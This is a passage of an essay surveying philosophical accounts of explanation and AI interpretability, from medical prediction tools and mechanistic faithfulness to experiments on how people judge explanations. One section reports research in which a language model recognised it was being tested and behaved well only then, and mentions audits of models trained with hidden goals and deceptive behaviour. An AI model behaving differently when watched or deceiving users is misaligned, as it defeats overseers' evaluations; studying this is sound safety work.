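| Further research | How the correlations fit with earlier studies of the brain | Highly explainable |
| Deciding whether to use it at a new hospital | Whether the correlations hold for different patients | Not fully explainable |
| Treating a patient | How to weigh the prediction against other evidence | Not fully explainable |

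The new hospital is a problem because one of the most important predictors is activity in the default mode network, a group of brain areas, and factors such as depression, antidepressants and childhood poverty affect this activity. Nobody knows whether such differences between patients would make the predictions unreliable. Now suppose the program predicts a poor outcome for a patient, but a blood test for an enzyme suggests recovery. If the same brain activity produces the enzyme, the two pieces of evidence are not independent, and a doctor who doesn't know this can't tell how much weight to give each.

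These verdicts are surprising for a calculation that anyone could do by hand. The doctors lack knowledge about brains, not about the calculation. Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* distinguishes understanding how a model works from explaining how the world works. On that distinction, the program is fully understandable, while recovery from a coma is not. Nyrup and Robinson partly allow for this by saying that the missing information need not be an explanation of the system, but then it is misleading to call the system itself less explainable. Their analysis is more useful as an account of what doctors need to know before relying on a prediction, since reading the formula isn't enough for that.

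Nyrup and Robinson also face a version of the astrology objection to van Fraassen. Suppose the program predicts that a patient won't recover, and the only purpose of explaining the prediction is to help his relatives tell a coherent story about his illness, true or not. If they believe in astrology, the positions of the planets would count as a good explanation. Nyrup and Robinson accept this, but reply that truth is nearly always among the purposes of a medical conversation, and that giving relatives only a comforting story would be paternalistic and possibly manipulative. Their reply moves the requirement of truth from the theory of explanation into medical ethics. Fleisher avoids the problem because he requires an explanation to contain information about causal patterns.

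Nyrup and five co-authors have since revised the framework. According to Aarhus University's *New article by Rune Nyrup* (2026), they now treat explaining as an interaction instead of a transfer of information, and say its quality depends on people's goals, tools and circumstances as well as on technical properties such as faithfulness. On this version, a better document alone could never be enough for the doctor, since she would also need a chance to ask about it and try things out.

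### Does anyone need the two words?

In *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan (2020) argues that "interpretability" and related words have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that people usually want interpretability for the sake of something else, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination. Treating its absence as the problem mistakes one possible solution for the problem. A bank worried about discrimination can compare how its system treats similar applicants from different groups, without interpreting the system.

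Fleisher answers the complaint about meaning with definitions. These don't answer the argument about ends, because a precisely defined property may still be unnecessary. *Philosophy of science at sea* (Beisbart and Räz 2022) accordingly lists clarifying the notion of interpretability and explaining its value as separate tasks for philosophers.

Some medical experience supports Krishnan. Nyrup and Robinson report on a hospital tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Clinicians wanted to know what data the tool used, how its developers had validated it and which decisions it was meant to support. They weren't interested in having it interpret the cause of the sepsis, because the treatment would be the same. Two specially trained nurses monitored the tool and turned its outputs into advice for the doctors. Grote similarly holds in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity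 matters in medicine insofar as it may stop a model from working for new patients or worsen the decisions clinicians make with the model.

But testing results without understanding them can leave people unprepared when conditions change. Boge and Mosig recall that the British navy gave sailors daily lemons against scurvy from 1797, after the surgeon James Lind had shown that lemons worked. For more than a century the remedy sometimes failed and nobody knew why. After vitamin C was discovered, people could explain that boiling the juice, storing it in copper and replacing Mediterranean lemons with West Indian limes had all weakened the remedy. Similarly, a hospital that has tested a network thoroughly on its current patients may be unable to explain why the network fails with a new scanner.

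Some of the ends also include understanding. According to Fleisher, the bank owes the applicant it refuses true reasons that she can follow. A statistical test for discrimination doesn't give her any. Krishnan's advice to state the end first is still useful here, because it makes clear that the bank owes her the reasons for one decision, which she could understand without understanding the whole system.

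## Faithfulness and human understanding in mechanistic interpretability

A bank that uses a model to decide on applications can give a refused applicant the true reasons only if someone can find out what happened inside the model. Mechanistic interpretability research explains a neural network's behaviour by its internal computations, for instance by locating the part of a language model that makes it refuse harmful requests. Researchers want more than a substitute model that reproduces the network's outputs, but they disagree about whether to judge an account of a network's internals by how well it matches the network, by what people can do with it, or by both.

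### Two ways to get 25

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, put the match first. They argue that a network that works on new data must contain structure that produces its success, so an explanation of the network has something to be right or wrong about. For them, an explanation is valid in mechanistic interpretability if it meets four conditions:

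- Model-level: it concerns the network itself and not the software around it, such as a program that lets the network use tools.
- Ontic: it refers to things that really exist in the network.
- Causal-mechanistic: it traces the causes step by step from input to output, without gaps.
- Falsifiable: it makes predictions that a test could show to be wrong.

None of these conditions mentions an audience. The ontic condition applies to texts, so one can accept it without holding that explanations are things in the world. LIME's marked mammogram fails the causal-mechanistic condition because it links patches of the image to the output without describing any of the steps in between.

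Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish two ways an explanation can fit a network. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its steps match the steps inside the network. To measure explanatory faithfulness, one runs the explanation as an algorithm and compares its values for each layer with the network's own, over some range of inputs.

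School algebra illustrates the difference. The formulas (a+b)² and a²+2ab+b² are equal for all values of a and b. Suppose a small network receives a = 2 and b = 3 and outputs 25.

| | (a+b)² | a²+2ab+b² |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate values | 5 | 4, 12 and 9 |
| Output | 25 | 25 |

If the network adds first and then squares, both formulas are behaviourally faithful to it, but only (a+b)² is explanatorily faithful. An engineer can test this by finding the node that holds 5 and changing its value to 6. The output becomes 36, as (a+b)² predicts. The longer formula has no step at which the value is 5, so it doesn't predict what this change will do.

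Nobody knows the steps of a large network's computation in advance, so Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow an argument from the philosophy of science, that the success of physics would be a miracle if its theories were nowhere near the truth. Similarly, if an explanation correctly predicts the values at every layer and the results of experiments that change those values, it would be a strange coincidence if the network worked in some quite different way. The argument is weaker the more easily a wrong explanation could have passed the same tests.

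### A perfect match that nobody can use

The printout of the mammogram network is as faithful as an explanation can be, because it lists the network's own values. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that every network has such a trace for every input, and that the trace amounts to a formal proof that the input gives the output. They count it as an explanation, but typically not a good one, because it is neither concise nor illuminating.

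They accept that whether a text is illuminating depends on who reads it. The best explanation, they say, depends on what concepts the interpreter already has, what she finds easy to understand, and what she wants to do. Someone who has to guarantee that a system is safe needs a more precise account than someone who wants to make crude changes to its behaviour.

Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, describe the same tension as a trade-off between faithfulness and ease of grasping. They quote a proposal by Søgaard to look for the explanation that minimises a weighted sum, much like the one LIME uses to choose its linear model:

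discrepancy from the model + λ × size of the explanation

Suppose the printout has a discrepancy of 0 and a size of 1,000, while a summary has a discrepancy of 10 and a size of 20. If λ is 0.001, the printout scores 1 and the summary 10.02, so the printout is better. If λ is 0.1, they score 100 and 12, so the summary is better. Unlike the discrepancy and the size, the choice of λ depends on the reader. Schuster and Boge would want more faithfulness for a researcher debugging a model than for a user deciding whether to trust one prediction.

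Of the three claims about understanding, the quality claim fits Ayonrinde and Jaburi best, because they treat the trace as a poor explanation rather than a failed one or none at all. They are not fully consistent, however, because elsewhere in the same paper they describe explanations as "those compressions that facilitate the understanding of phenomena", which is the constitutive claim. The trace would not be an explanation by that description, since it compresses nothing and helps nobody understand.

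Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, try to say what makes one valid explanation better than another. They were prompted partly by two teams' apparently valid but incompatible explanations of the same model. They recommend virtues such as accuracy, simplicity, unification and success with new data, which they value as signs that an explanation is true.

If brevity matters only as a sign of truth, it is useful when people don't know which of two explanations is true. It then cannot account for what is wrong with a complete list of a network's weights and the rule for using them, because nobody doubts that the list is true. The list predicts every intermediate value and every output, for new inputs as well as old ones. Its obvious fault is its length, which matters because somebody has to read it. Even people who judge explanations by their brevity therefore have to refer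 to an audience to say why the list is a bad explanation.

### Concepts that no human could grasp

A network's output might depend on a property for which people have no concept, though they could often learn the concept with some effort. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term "alien concepts" only for those that matter to the network's computation but that nobody can translate into terms humans understand. They conjecture that such concepts are rare or absent, and call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of a certain class of intelligent systems, while in its weak form they can understand most of the important behaviour. Both forms allow people plenty of time and the help of good explanations, external memory and other tools.

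They offer no argument that the principle is true, but they think mechanistic interpretability cannot succeed if even the weak form is false. The principle also needs a clearer limit on length. They suggest that an understandable explanation should be relatively short, for example with its length growing more slowly than the number of weights. For a network with N weights, a length of N to the power 0.9 would satisfy this. If N is a trillion, that is about 63 billion symbols, enough to fill more than 100,000 books. No one could read that in a lifetime, so a limit based only on network size does not guarantee that a person could understand the explanation.

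Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite research in which chess grandmasters improved after studying concepts that researchers had extracted from a chess program. This is some evidence that experts can learn new concepts from machines. It cannot show that they could learn all of a machine's concepts, because researchers can teach only the ones they have managed to extract.

If a network did depend on an alien concept, the positions in the philosophical dispute would describe it differently.

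| Position | What follows for the network's output |
|---|---|
| Salmon and Craver | It has an explanation in the world, which nobody can understand |
| Erasmus and colleagues | It is explainable, but nobody can interpret the part of the explanation that involves the concept |
| Quality claim | It has an explanation that is poor for every human audience |
| Success claim | It has an explanation that fails with every human audience |
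| Potochnik | It has causes but no explanation |
| Wilkenfeld | It may have an explanation, if some other kind of mind could use it to understand |

Alien concepts would give Erasmus and colleagues the example they lacked against Potochnik, an accurate account that no human could understand. She could still deny that it was an explanation, but the disagreement would be harder to ignore. As long as researchers may still find an understandable account, both sides can tell a hospital to wait for one. If the hospital's network used an alien concept, Erasmus and colleagues would tell the hospital that the network was explainable, while Potochnik would say that it never would be.

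### Does the evidence favour one explanation?

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The analysis made so many comparisons that some were bound to look significant by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability research has a similar problem, because many of its methods give plausible explanations even for neural networks with random weights. In the paper's demonstration, a simple classifier used the values inside an untrained language model to predict, with some success, whether sentences from film reviews were positive.

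Such results weaken the argument from miracles. If an explanation's predictions also succeed for a random network, that success is no evidence that training produced the mechanism the explanation describes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi can reply that they require success at every layer and under interventions, which is harder to achieve. But the Dead Salmons paper reports that some causal methods also found explanations in random networks, so researchers have to compare each result with one from a random network.

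The paper proposes to treat an explanation as a surrogate model that answers chosen questions about the network. Researchers first declare which questions it must answer, which kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they will measure error. The best explanation e is then the one with the lowest average error:

L(e) = average over the questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

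D measures the difference between the two answers. On this view, a network has no single correct explanation, because people want to know different things. Once they declare the task, however, the best explanation no longer depends on what they think.

In the example with 25, if researchers ask only about outputs, both formulas have an error of zero. They cannot tell the formulas apart on this evidence, and the paper would have them report both. If they also ask what happens when the engineer changes 5 to 6, the answer favours (a+b)². Large networks are often harder because they contain redundant routes to the same output. Suppose a network calculates the sum in both ways and outputs the larger result. An engineer who switches off either route still gets 25 from the other. If she has found only one route, that route is sufficient for the output, but she would be wrong to call it *the* mechanism.

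In this framework, as in van Fraassen's, people's interests determine the question and the facts then determine the answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* explicitly excludes studies of what people understand, but it also says that interpretability is meant to help human understanding. It recommends considering explanations that people can simulate in their heads, which may mean explanations with only a handful of interacting parts. The audience's abilities can therefore affect which explanations are candidates, even though the measure of error does not refer to those abilities.

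Joshi and colleagues ask for causal criteria instead of a general measure of error. They distinguish three kinds of claim, which they illustrate with a language model that refuses some requests:

- Association: certain internal values go together with refusals.
- Intervention: changing those values changes how often the model refuses.
- Counterfactual: for one particular request that the model answered, a certain change would have made it refuse.

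Evidence for one kind of claim doesn't establish the next kind. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. Joshi and colleagues attribute this more to the field's unsettled vocabulary than to its findings.

The doctor's question about one patient's image needs a counterfactual answer. An engineer can run the same image through the model again with an internal value changed. To say that the density of the tissue made the difference, he would also have to show that the value represents density and that he had not changed anything else that mattered. Even with good evidence, the available experiments may be unable to distinguish between several explanations. Explanatory faithfulness would still be a clear standard, but nobody could yet say which of those explanations met it best.

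### Useful without being understood

Some researchers prefer to judge interpretability by results. When Anthropic tested its language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour was 0 percent, but the model had become good at recognising tests and behaving well in them. Researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to calculate a direction in the model's internal values that corresponded to recognising a test. When they subtracted this direction while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8 percent. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* uses this case to argue that researchers should measure progress by tasks that stand in for their real goals, rather than by how completely they have reverse-engineered a network.

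The main result was an application, and Google DeepMind stresses that the researchers had a very incomplete understanding of the model. So a method can be useful for a task without giving anyone much understanding. Conversely, an engineer might understand exactly why a network confuses two kinds of image but be unable to correct it without breaking something else.

Joshi and colleagues reply that success at a task supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out rival accounts that would do equally well at the task but fail elsewhere. The subtraction might work on one model's tests but not on the next model's. This is a good reason not to rely on usefulness alone when the stakes are high, but it concerns how far a result generalises. A method could work reliably on every model without anyone understanding why, just as lemons would have worked reliably against scurvy if the navy had always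 used fresh ones.

Some tasks do test understanding. Google DeepMind recommends one in which a team trains a model to pursue a hidden goal and other researchers try to discover it. They succeed only if they learn something true about the model. Google DeepMind also suggests predicting which small change to a prompt will stop a model from acting deceptively, which resembles the tests of prediction that both de Regt and Speith et al. would use. Whether usefulness is evidence of understanding therefore depends on whether people could complete the task without understanding anything.

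### Must the audience be human?

AI systems now write many explanations of networks, and often read them as well. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents propose, test and refine explanations of a model's features. A feature here is a pattern in a network's internal values that responds to something in the input.

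In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained language models to describe such patterns. For a pattern that responds to "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good description is "city names". To score a description, they had another language model use it to predict how strongly the pattern would respond to each word of a text. The score was the correlation between these predictions and the actual responses.

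Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.50 when it described whole sets of its own internal values, a harder test than describing the features used in training. When other models described Llama-3.1-8B's values, a different model of about the same size scored 0.21, and a much larger Llama model scored at most 0.34. The larger model had scored only 0.13 before the researchers gave it a better starting point for translating the smaller model's values into its own. Self-explanation may therefore work well partly because the explainer already represents things in the same way, and not because it has a special power to inspect itself.

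A description of a feature can score well without anyone reading it, and a high score does not establish that the description is a faithful explanation. Joshi and colleagues point out that such a description may predict when the feature responds without identifying what the feature does in the rest of the calculation.

Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-imodels*, go further and design statistical models for AI agents to read. They score a model by printing it as text and asking a language model 200 questions about it. The text might be

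y = 2.98x₀ + 1.97x₁ + 0.03x₂ + 0.01

and one question might be what the model predicts when x₀ is 2 and the other inputs are 0. The answer is 5.97. In an example with a formula of this kind, the language model answered three questions correctly but could not work out which input would give a stated output. The formula contained everything it needed. Singh and colleagues say a decision tree would have made this question easier, because it displays its predictions at the ends of its branches.

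Like the doctor with the printout, an AI reader can therefore have all the information and be unable to use it in the form it receives. When Singh and colleagues gave four AI agents models designed for AI readers, the agents' scores on a set of data-analysis problems, as graded by another language model, rose by 8 to 73 percent. These results don't show whether people would find the same models easy to read.

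That question matters more when an AI system stands in for a human audience. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains two models to predict another model's outputs, one with explanations and one without. It uses the difference in their accuracy to estimate how much the explanations would help people. This estimate is only as good as the evidence that people and models benefit from the same explanations, for which the paper relies on an established correlation with human ratings. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026) separately checks whether a text is faithful to the evidence and whether it suits its readers. It tests suitability by using language models as judges and studying people from each intended audience.

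Potochnik's argument does not clearly exclude an AI audience. It rests on the limits of human minds, but the language model that failed with the formula is limited too, so the argument supports requiring only that the audience be limited. To require a human audience, she would need a further reason, such as that science exists to give people understanding. Wilkenfeld's definition does not restrict understanding to humans. If understanding is an ability to use a representation, a system that answers many new questions about a model has at least some of that ability. A critic could object that the system performs well without grasping anything, but the same question arises about people's abilities.

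Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, insist on human understanding for the practical reason that people may otherwise fall further and further behind the systems they use. They propose that a language model should teach its users about itself in conversation, keeping track of what each user already knows, and they compare it to a teacher whose success depends on the student's comprehension. They admit that such conversations may miss important behaviour and that the method may be unsuitable for a model that deceives its users. They think language models can only partly replace people in testing the method.

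Suppose an AI system could follow the whole mammogram printout and told the doctor that the classification was sound. She would be trusting the system, as she might trust the engineer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare predictions of this kind to an oracle's prophecies. If the system instead told her which features of the tissue had mattered, she might understand the explanation perfectly, but someone would still have to check it against the network.

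## Experiments on explanation and understanding

If an AI system showed the doctor which features of the tissue had mattered, experimenters could test whether she understood the account or only felt that she did. They can also test claims about what people are willing to call an explanation, which philosophers usually make without evidence. Opponents of the pragmatic accounts often describe a text or computer simulation too complex for anyone to follow and say that it is obviously still an explanation. At one meeting of philosophers who study mechanisms, a participant asked whether such a simulation had to give understanding to explain. Only one of about forty people thought so.

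### Accounts that nobody can follow

Braverman, Clevenger and colleagues (2012), in *Intelligibility is Necessary for Scientific Explanation, but Accuracy May Not Be*, recruited 297 people online and gave each of them three short stories about scientists investigating the origin of life, colour experiences or gamma-ray bursts. In one story, a Dr Nikro works out how colour experiences arise in the brain and posts his calculations on a web page that few people visit. Some versions said that specialists could understand the event from the scientist's work, and others said that nobody ever could. The versions also varied in whether the work was true.

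Participants rated how strongly they agreed that the work was an explanation, from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree). They knew they could separately rate how good and how satisfying it was, which made them less likely to confuse a bad explanation with no explanation. The researchers excluded repeat participants and answers from people who had misread a story, leaving 683 ratings. They compared participants who had taken at least five college science courses with those who had taken fewer.

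| What the story said about the work | Five or more science courses | Fewer than five |
|---|---|---|
| Understandable and accurate | 0.77 | 1.29 |
| Understandable and possibly accurate | 0.97 | 1.31 |
| Understandable, but later proved false | 0.09 | −0.14 |
| Understandable only with a better memory and attention span than humans have | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Understandable only to beings who can think in extra dimensions | −0.36 | −0.24 |
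| A text too complex for anyone | −0.73 | −0.71 |
| A text too exotic for anyone | −1.10 | −0.86 |
| A simulation too complex for anyone | −0.37 | −0.61 |

Both groups tended to deny that work nobody could understand was an explanation, which favours the constitutive claim. The statistical support is much stronger for people with less science training, who rated all three kinds of incomprehensible work significantly lower than the accurate, understandable kind. People with more training rated only the exotic text significantly lower. Because the researchers made eighteen comparisons, they required a p-value below 0.0027. In the group with more training, the p-value for the overly complex text, which is the closest match to the printout of the mammogram network, was 0.004. The researchers also acknowledge that taking five college courses does not make someone a scientist.

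People also disagreed much more than the averages suggest. Ratings of the over-complex text varied so widely that some people in each group must have called it an explanation. Some people outside philosophy would therefore agree with a philosopher who thinks the printout explains the network's output.

The second half of the paper's title, about accuracy, has weaker support. People with more science training rated false accounts lower on average than accurate ones, 0.09 against 0.77, but the difference was not significant. With 22 ratings of one kind and 26 of the other, the study could easily have missed a real difference. People with less training did distinguish the two by a wide margin.

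Scientists' writing also suggests that accuracy matters to them. Lombrozo, in *Explanation*, describes Overton's survey of 781 articles in *Science*, more than 45 percent of which contained "explain" or a close variant. The articles often qualified the word, as in "could explain" or "may not explain". This caution would be odd if scientists thought that a merely possible account already explained something.

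The stories about superior beings bear on Potochnik's requirement that explanations be able to create *human* understanding. The less trained group rated work that only such beings could understand significantly lower than work that was possibly accurate and that people could understand. The more trained group did not rate it significantly lower, so they may have been willing to accept an explanation that no human could follow, as Wilkenfeld's definition allows. But their ratings did drop, from 0.97 to 0.29 when the beings had a better memory and to −0.36 when they could think in extra dimensions, and with so few participants it is again hard to say that this group saw no difference.

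### Does anyone have to have understood it yet?

Five members of the same team, led by Jonathan Waskan, published further experiments in 2014. In the first, as Lombrozo reports, participants read about a scientist who produces a model of how distant galaxies give off bursts of gamma rays. In one version of the story, a normal human could use the model to understand the bursts, and someone had done so. In another, people could understand them this way but nobody had yet. In a third, the model was too complex for anyone ever to do so. Participants were significantly more willing to call the model an explanation when someone had understood the bursts than in either of the other versions.

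Asking people directly whether something is an explanation may make them think about definitions instead of using the word as they usually would, so Waskan's team tried an indirect method. Participants read an article about a Dr Brown's model of gamma-ray bursts, and later had to say whether it had contained a sentence stating that the model provided an explanation. The article had no such sentence, but people who thought of the model as an explanation should be more likely to remember reading one.

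More than 80 percent of participants misremembered the sentence when Dr Brown had understood the bursts, compared with about 50 percent both when understanding was merely possible and when it was impossible. Practising scientists showed the same pattern but erred less often overall. This is the best evidence that scientists, too, connect explanation with understanding.

Requiring actual understanding is also more than most pragmatists want. Braverman and colleagues had predicted that the *capacity* to produce understanding would be enough, much as salt counts as soluble before it dissolves. Potochnik and Wilkenfeld require only this capacity. If the judgments in the later experiments were right, Dr Brown's paper would become an explanation only when somebody first understood it, even though its text had not changed.

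There are two reasons for caution. In the first experiment, 27 percent of the people who read that the model could give understanding still said it was too complex for other scientists. They may have assumed that nobody could gain understanding from it because nobody had yet done so. In the memory experiment, Dr Brown came to understand the bursts by finding "high-level (coarse-grained) structures and behavioral patterns" in his simulations. Lombrozo points out that participants may have responded to the existence of those patterns rather than to his understanding. Someone like Strevens could then say that the patterns were the explanation and that the model without them was incomplete, much as the printout is incomplete.

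### The vice-president and the chairman

Experiments can avoid this problem by keeping the words of an explanation the same and varying only who understands them. Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo did this in *Explanation classification depends on understanding*, using a story in which the vice-president of a company proposes a profitable new program to the chairman. The vice-president says that the program will increase production and therefore carbon emissions. The chairman replies that he cares only about profit. The program then harms the environment.

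The story comes from research on the side-effect effect. When people hear that a chairman who was indifferent to the environment harmed it, they tend to say he did so intentionally. When they hear that he was equally indifferent but helped it, they tend to say he did not do so intentionally. One explanation is that breaking a norm reveals more about a person's mind than following one, because the person must have had a strong enough reason to break it. Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo therefore used the effect as a sign that a judgment depends on what people think is going on in someone's mind.

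In their first experiment, 209 people rated the chairman's understanding higher when the program broke an industry norm than when it complied with one. In the second, 292 people also rated whether the vice-president had "offered the chairman an explanation". On a scale from 1 to 7, the average was 5.80 when the program broke the norm and 5.46 when it complied. As a check, the researchers asked how likely it was that a faulty recorder in the next room had captured the vice-president's words. Those ratings did not differ significantly between the two cases, so breaking the norm did not simply raise every rating.

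The third experiment, with 382 people, is the most informative for the dispute about explanation. Here the story stated whether each man understood why the program would harm the environment. Once it did, the norm no longer had a significant overall effect on whether people said that the vice-president had offered an explanation (4.40 when the program broke it, 4.33 when it complied). Understanding had a large effect:

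| | Chairman understood | Chairman did not understand |
|---|---|---|
| Vice-president understood | 5.70 | 4.78 |
| Vice-president did not understand | 3.93 | 3.08 |

The listener's understanding raised the ratings, as the pragmatic accounts predict. But when only the vice-president understood, the average rating was still above the scale's midpoint of 4, so people generally did not treat the listener's understanding as necessary. They seem to have thought that someone can offer an explanation that the listener does not understand. This fits the success claim and the quality claim better than it fits any requirement that the listener actually understand.

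The speaker's understanding mattered more than the listener's, which surprised Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo. Wilkenfeld's theory concerns the audience's understanding, and Achinstein's concerns the speaker's intention to produce it. Turri's norm, that an explanation should express the explainer's understanding, fits the result better. By the same standard, an engineer who sent the doctor a printout would have a weaker claim to have offered an explanation if the engineer could not follow it.

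The size of the effect of the speaker's understanding is hard to judge, however, because participants did not fully accept what they read. They rated the chairman's understanding at 5.86 when the story said that both men understood, but at only 4.32 when it said that the chairman understood and the vice-president did not. They may have doubted that anyone could learn why something happens from a man who did not know. Part of the apparent effect of the speaker's understanding could therefore be an effect of the listener's perceived understanding.

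Hempel could accept all these results. He granted that whether an account explains something *to* someone depends on the person, and "offered the chairman an explanation" describes an act with a recipient. In a follow-up with 1,253 people, some participants judged whether what the vice-president said "amounted to an explanation", a phrase closer to the sense Hempel cared about. They agreed less, averaging 4.78 against 5.43 for "offered", and breaking the norm still raised the ratings. But the follow-up did not vary who understood, so the strongest experiment is about acts of explaining and not about the explanations they produce.

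Understanding might also be evidence that someone has given an explanation, without being part of what an explanation is. If someone leaves a meeting knowing why a program will do harm, it is reasonable to infer that somebody explained it, just as wet hair is a reason to think that a person has been out in the rain. Khalifa and Strevens could say that participants reasoned this way.

Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo reply with a statistical analysis of their second experiment. They found that the norm affected judgments of explanation through judgments of understanding, and found no significant effect in the opposite direction. But the 95 percent confidence intervals for the two effects, 0.08 to 0.37 and −0.01 to 0.27, overlap so much that there is little evidence for one direction over the other. Their better argument is that the effect of the norm disappeared when the story specified who understood.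 This shows that understanding affects judgments of explanation, but not whether people treat it as evidence of explanation or as part of the definition.

### What judgments about a word can show

Even if every participant had agreed that an incomprehensible text is not an explanation, they could all have been wrong, as people were when they called whales fish. Braverman and colleagues therefore make their conclusion about explanation itself conditional. They write that research on what people find intelligible will reveal what explanations are, insofar as people's concept of explanation picks out a real kind of thing.

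Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo concede that their data do not settle how anyone ought to classify explanations, but they give three reasons to pay attention to ordinary judgments anyway. First, it would be simpler if the technical concept were continuous with the everyday one, so philosophers should start from that assumption. Second, a philosopher who ignores how people use a word may clarify a different concept from the one they were asking about. Third, if ordinary judgments are biased, philosophers probably share the bias and would benefit from knowing about it.

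Ordinary people's judgments about explanation sometimes conflict with those of nearly everyone in the debate. *Metaphysical Explanation* reports experiments on explanations that do not cite causes, such as the claim that a set with one member exists because its member does. Philosophers who accept this claim deny that the member exists because the set does. The researchers recruited 1,279 people online and analysed the answers of the 867 who had followed the instructions. In all three cases tested, participants tended to accept the explanation in both directions.

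One case involved two claims, that Fred is stressed because he has high levels of the hormone cortisol and that he has high cortisol because he is stressed. Accepting both is sensible, since stress raises cortisol and participants may have been thinking of causes. This is a weaker excuse for their answers about sets. If ordinary judgments decided what explanation is, philosophers would have to give up the view that such explanations run in only one direction. They might also have to give up the view that a flagpole's height explains the length of its shadow but not the reverse. Few pragmatists would welcome this, but they cannot treat the judgments as authoritative only when the judgments favour them.

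The experiments weaken one objectivist argument. A philosopher who says that an incomprehensible simulation is *obviously* an explanation relies on a judgment that many people do not share. The vote among the philosophers of mechanisms may reflect their training more than the nature of explanation. Hempel's case does not depend on that judgment, because he was proposing a concept for science to use, and a survey cannot refute such a proposal.

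### Zippers, locks and helicopters

Studies of the word "explanation" do not settle whether people who receive explanations understand anything as a result. In *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002), the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil found that people judge their own understanding poorly. In their first study, sixteen Yale graduate students rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood devices such as zippers, cylinder locks and helicopters. They then wrote a step-by-step explanation of how some of the devices worked and rated their understanding again. They also answered a question that required real understanding, such as how a helicopter changes from hovering to flying forwards.

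People rated their understanding of a device lower once they had tried to explain how it worked. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth and found it again in larger groups of students. Ratings hardly fell when people had to describe a procedure, such as baking biscuits, or retell the plot of a film, so the illusion was not a matter of general overconfidence. It was strongest for devices with many visible parts. People seem to mistake what they could work out by looking at a device's parts for something they already know.

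In three later experiments, people who had tried to explain one phenomenon, such as how a zipper works, then reported knowing less about very different ones, such as how snow forms. Part of the original fall in ratings may therefore come from a general loss of confidence rather than from people discovering a particular gap in their knowledge.

In *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, Cruz and Lombrozo report nine experiments, with 6,698 participants, on when technical terms make a scientific explanation more satisfying to non-experts. Jargon could make an explanation more satisfying even though it made the explanation harder to comprehend. Readers apparently assumed that the unfamiliar words filled gaps in defective explanations, including circular ones. They rated explanations with jargon less highly when they had to answer follow-up questions or write explanations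 of their own.

These results support Trout's suspicion of the sense of understanding, and the pragmatists can share that suspicion. They count against anyone in either school who would conclude that the doctor understood an explanation because she said she found it satisfying.

### Can people predict what the model will do?

Researchers who study AI explanations can check for the illusion by asking people what the model will do with a new input. This is a simple case of the what-if questions that *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* uses to measure understanding. It also tests one of the abilities that Speith and colleagues list.

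In an early experiment of this kind, *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal tested five methods, including LIME, on models that classified short texts or rows of data in a table. Participants predicted a model's outputs before and after studying explanations of its behaviour. They did not see explanations of the test inputs, because those might have given the answers away. Hase and Bansal found clear evidence of improvement in very few cases. LIME helped with the tables but not with the texts, and one other method helped people predict how a change to an input would alter the output. Participants also rated the explanations, but their ratings did not predict which explanations helped.

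In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021), Michael Chromik, Malin Eiband and colleagues tested for the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to overestimate how well they understand how something works. They gave a table of explanations based on SHAP to people without technical training, 40 in supervised sessions and 107 online. Participants had to work out the model's general behavior from explanations of single outputs. They became less confident that they understood the model after the researchers tested them on it, as happened in the earlier experiments with zippers and locks.

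Follow-up questions reduced the appeal of jargon, so discussing an AI system's outputs with it might also dispel the illusion. Gaole He, Nilay Aishwarya and Ujwal Gadiraju tested this in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025). Participants decided on loan applications with advice from an AI system. Some could consult a dashboard of standard explanations, and others could ask for the same kinds of explanation in conversation. The conversation group understood the system better and trusted it more than the dashboard group did. But both groups followed the system's advice too often when it was wrong, and a conversational assistant that used a large language model made this worse.

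He and colleagues suggest that an illusion of explanatory depth caused the overreliance. This is plausible but not established, because people can rely too much on advice for other reasons, such as wanting to finish quickly. Participants in these conversations asked the questions, whereas readers in the jargon experiments had to answer questions from the researchers. A doctor who chats with a system about a mammogram may never have to explain it herself, so she may not notice what she cannot explain.

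Explanations that a language model writes for its own answers raise a similar problem. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Mark Steyvers, Heliodoro Tejeda and colleagues asked people to judge from such an explanation how likely the model's answer was to be correct. People overestimated the model's accuracy when they read its default explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. The study tested whether people could judge the answers, not whether they understood how the model had produced them, so it is only indirect evidence about understanding.

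A person could pass a prediction test with a false idea of how the model works, just as the surrogate predicted a bank's refusals from income when the bank's model relied on postcodes. A person could also understand how a network works in general and still be unable to predict a particular output, because the calculation is too long to do in her head. To tell such cases apart, an experimenter would need to include inputs for which rival accounts of the model give different predictions, such as an applicant with a low income and a favourable postcode.

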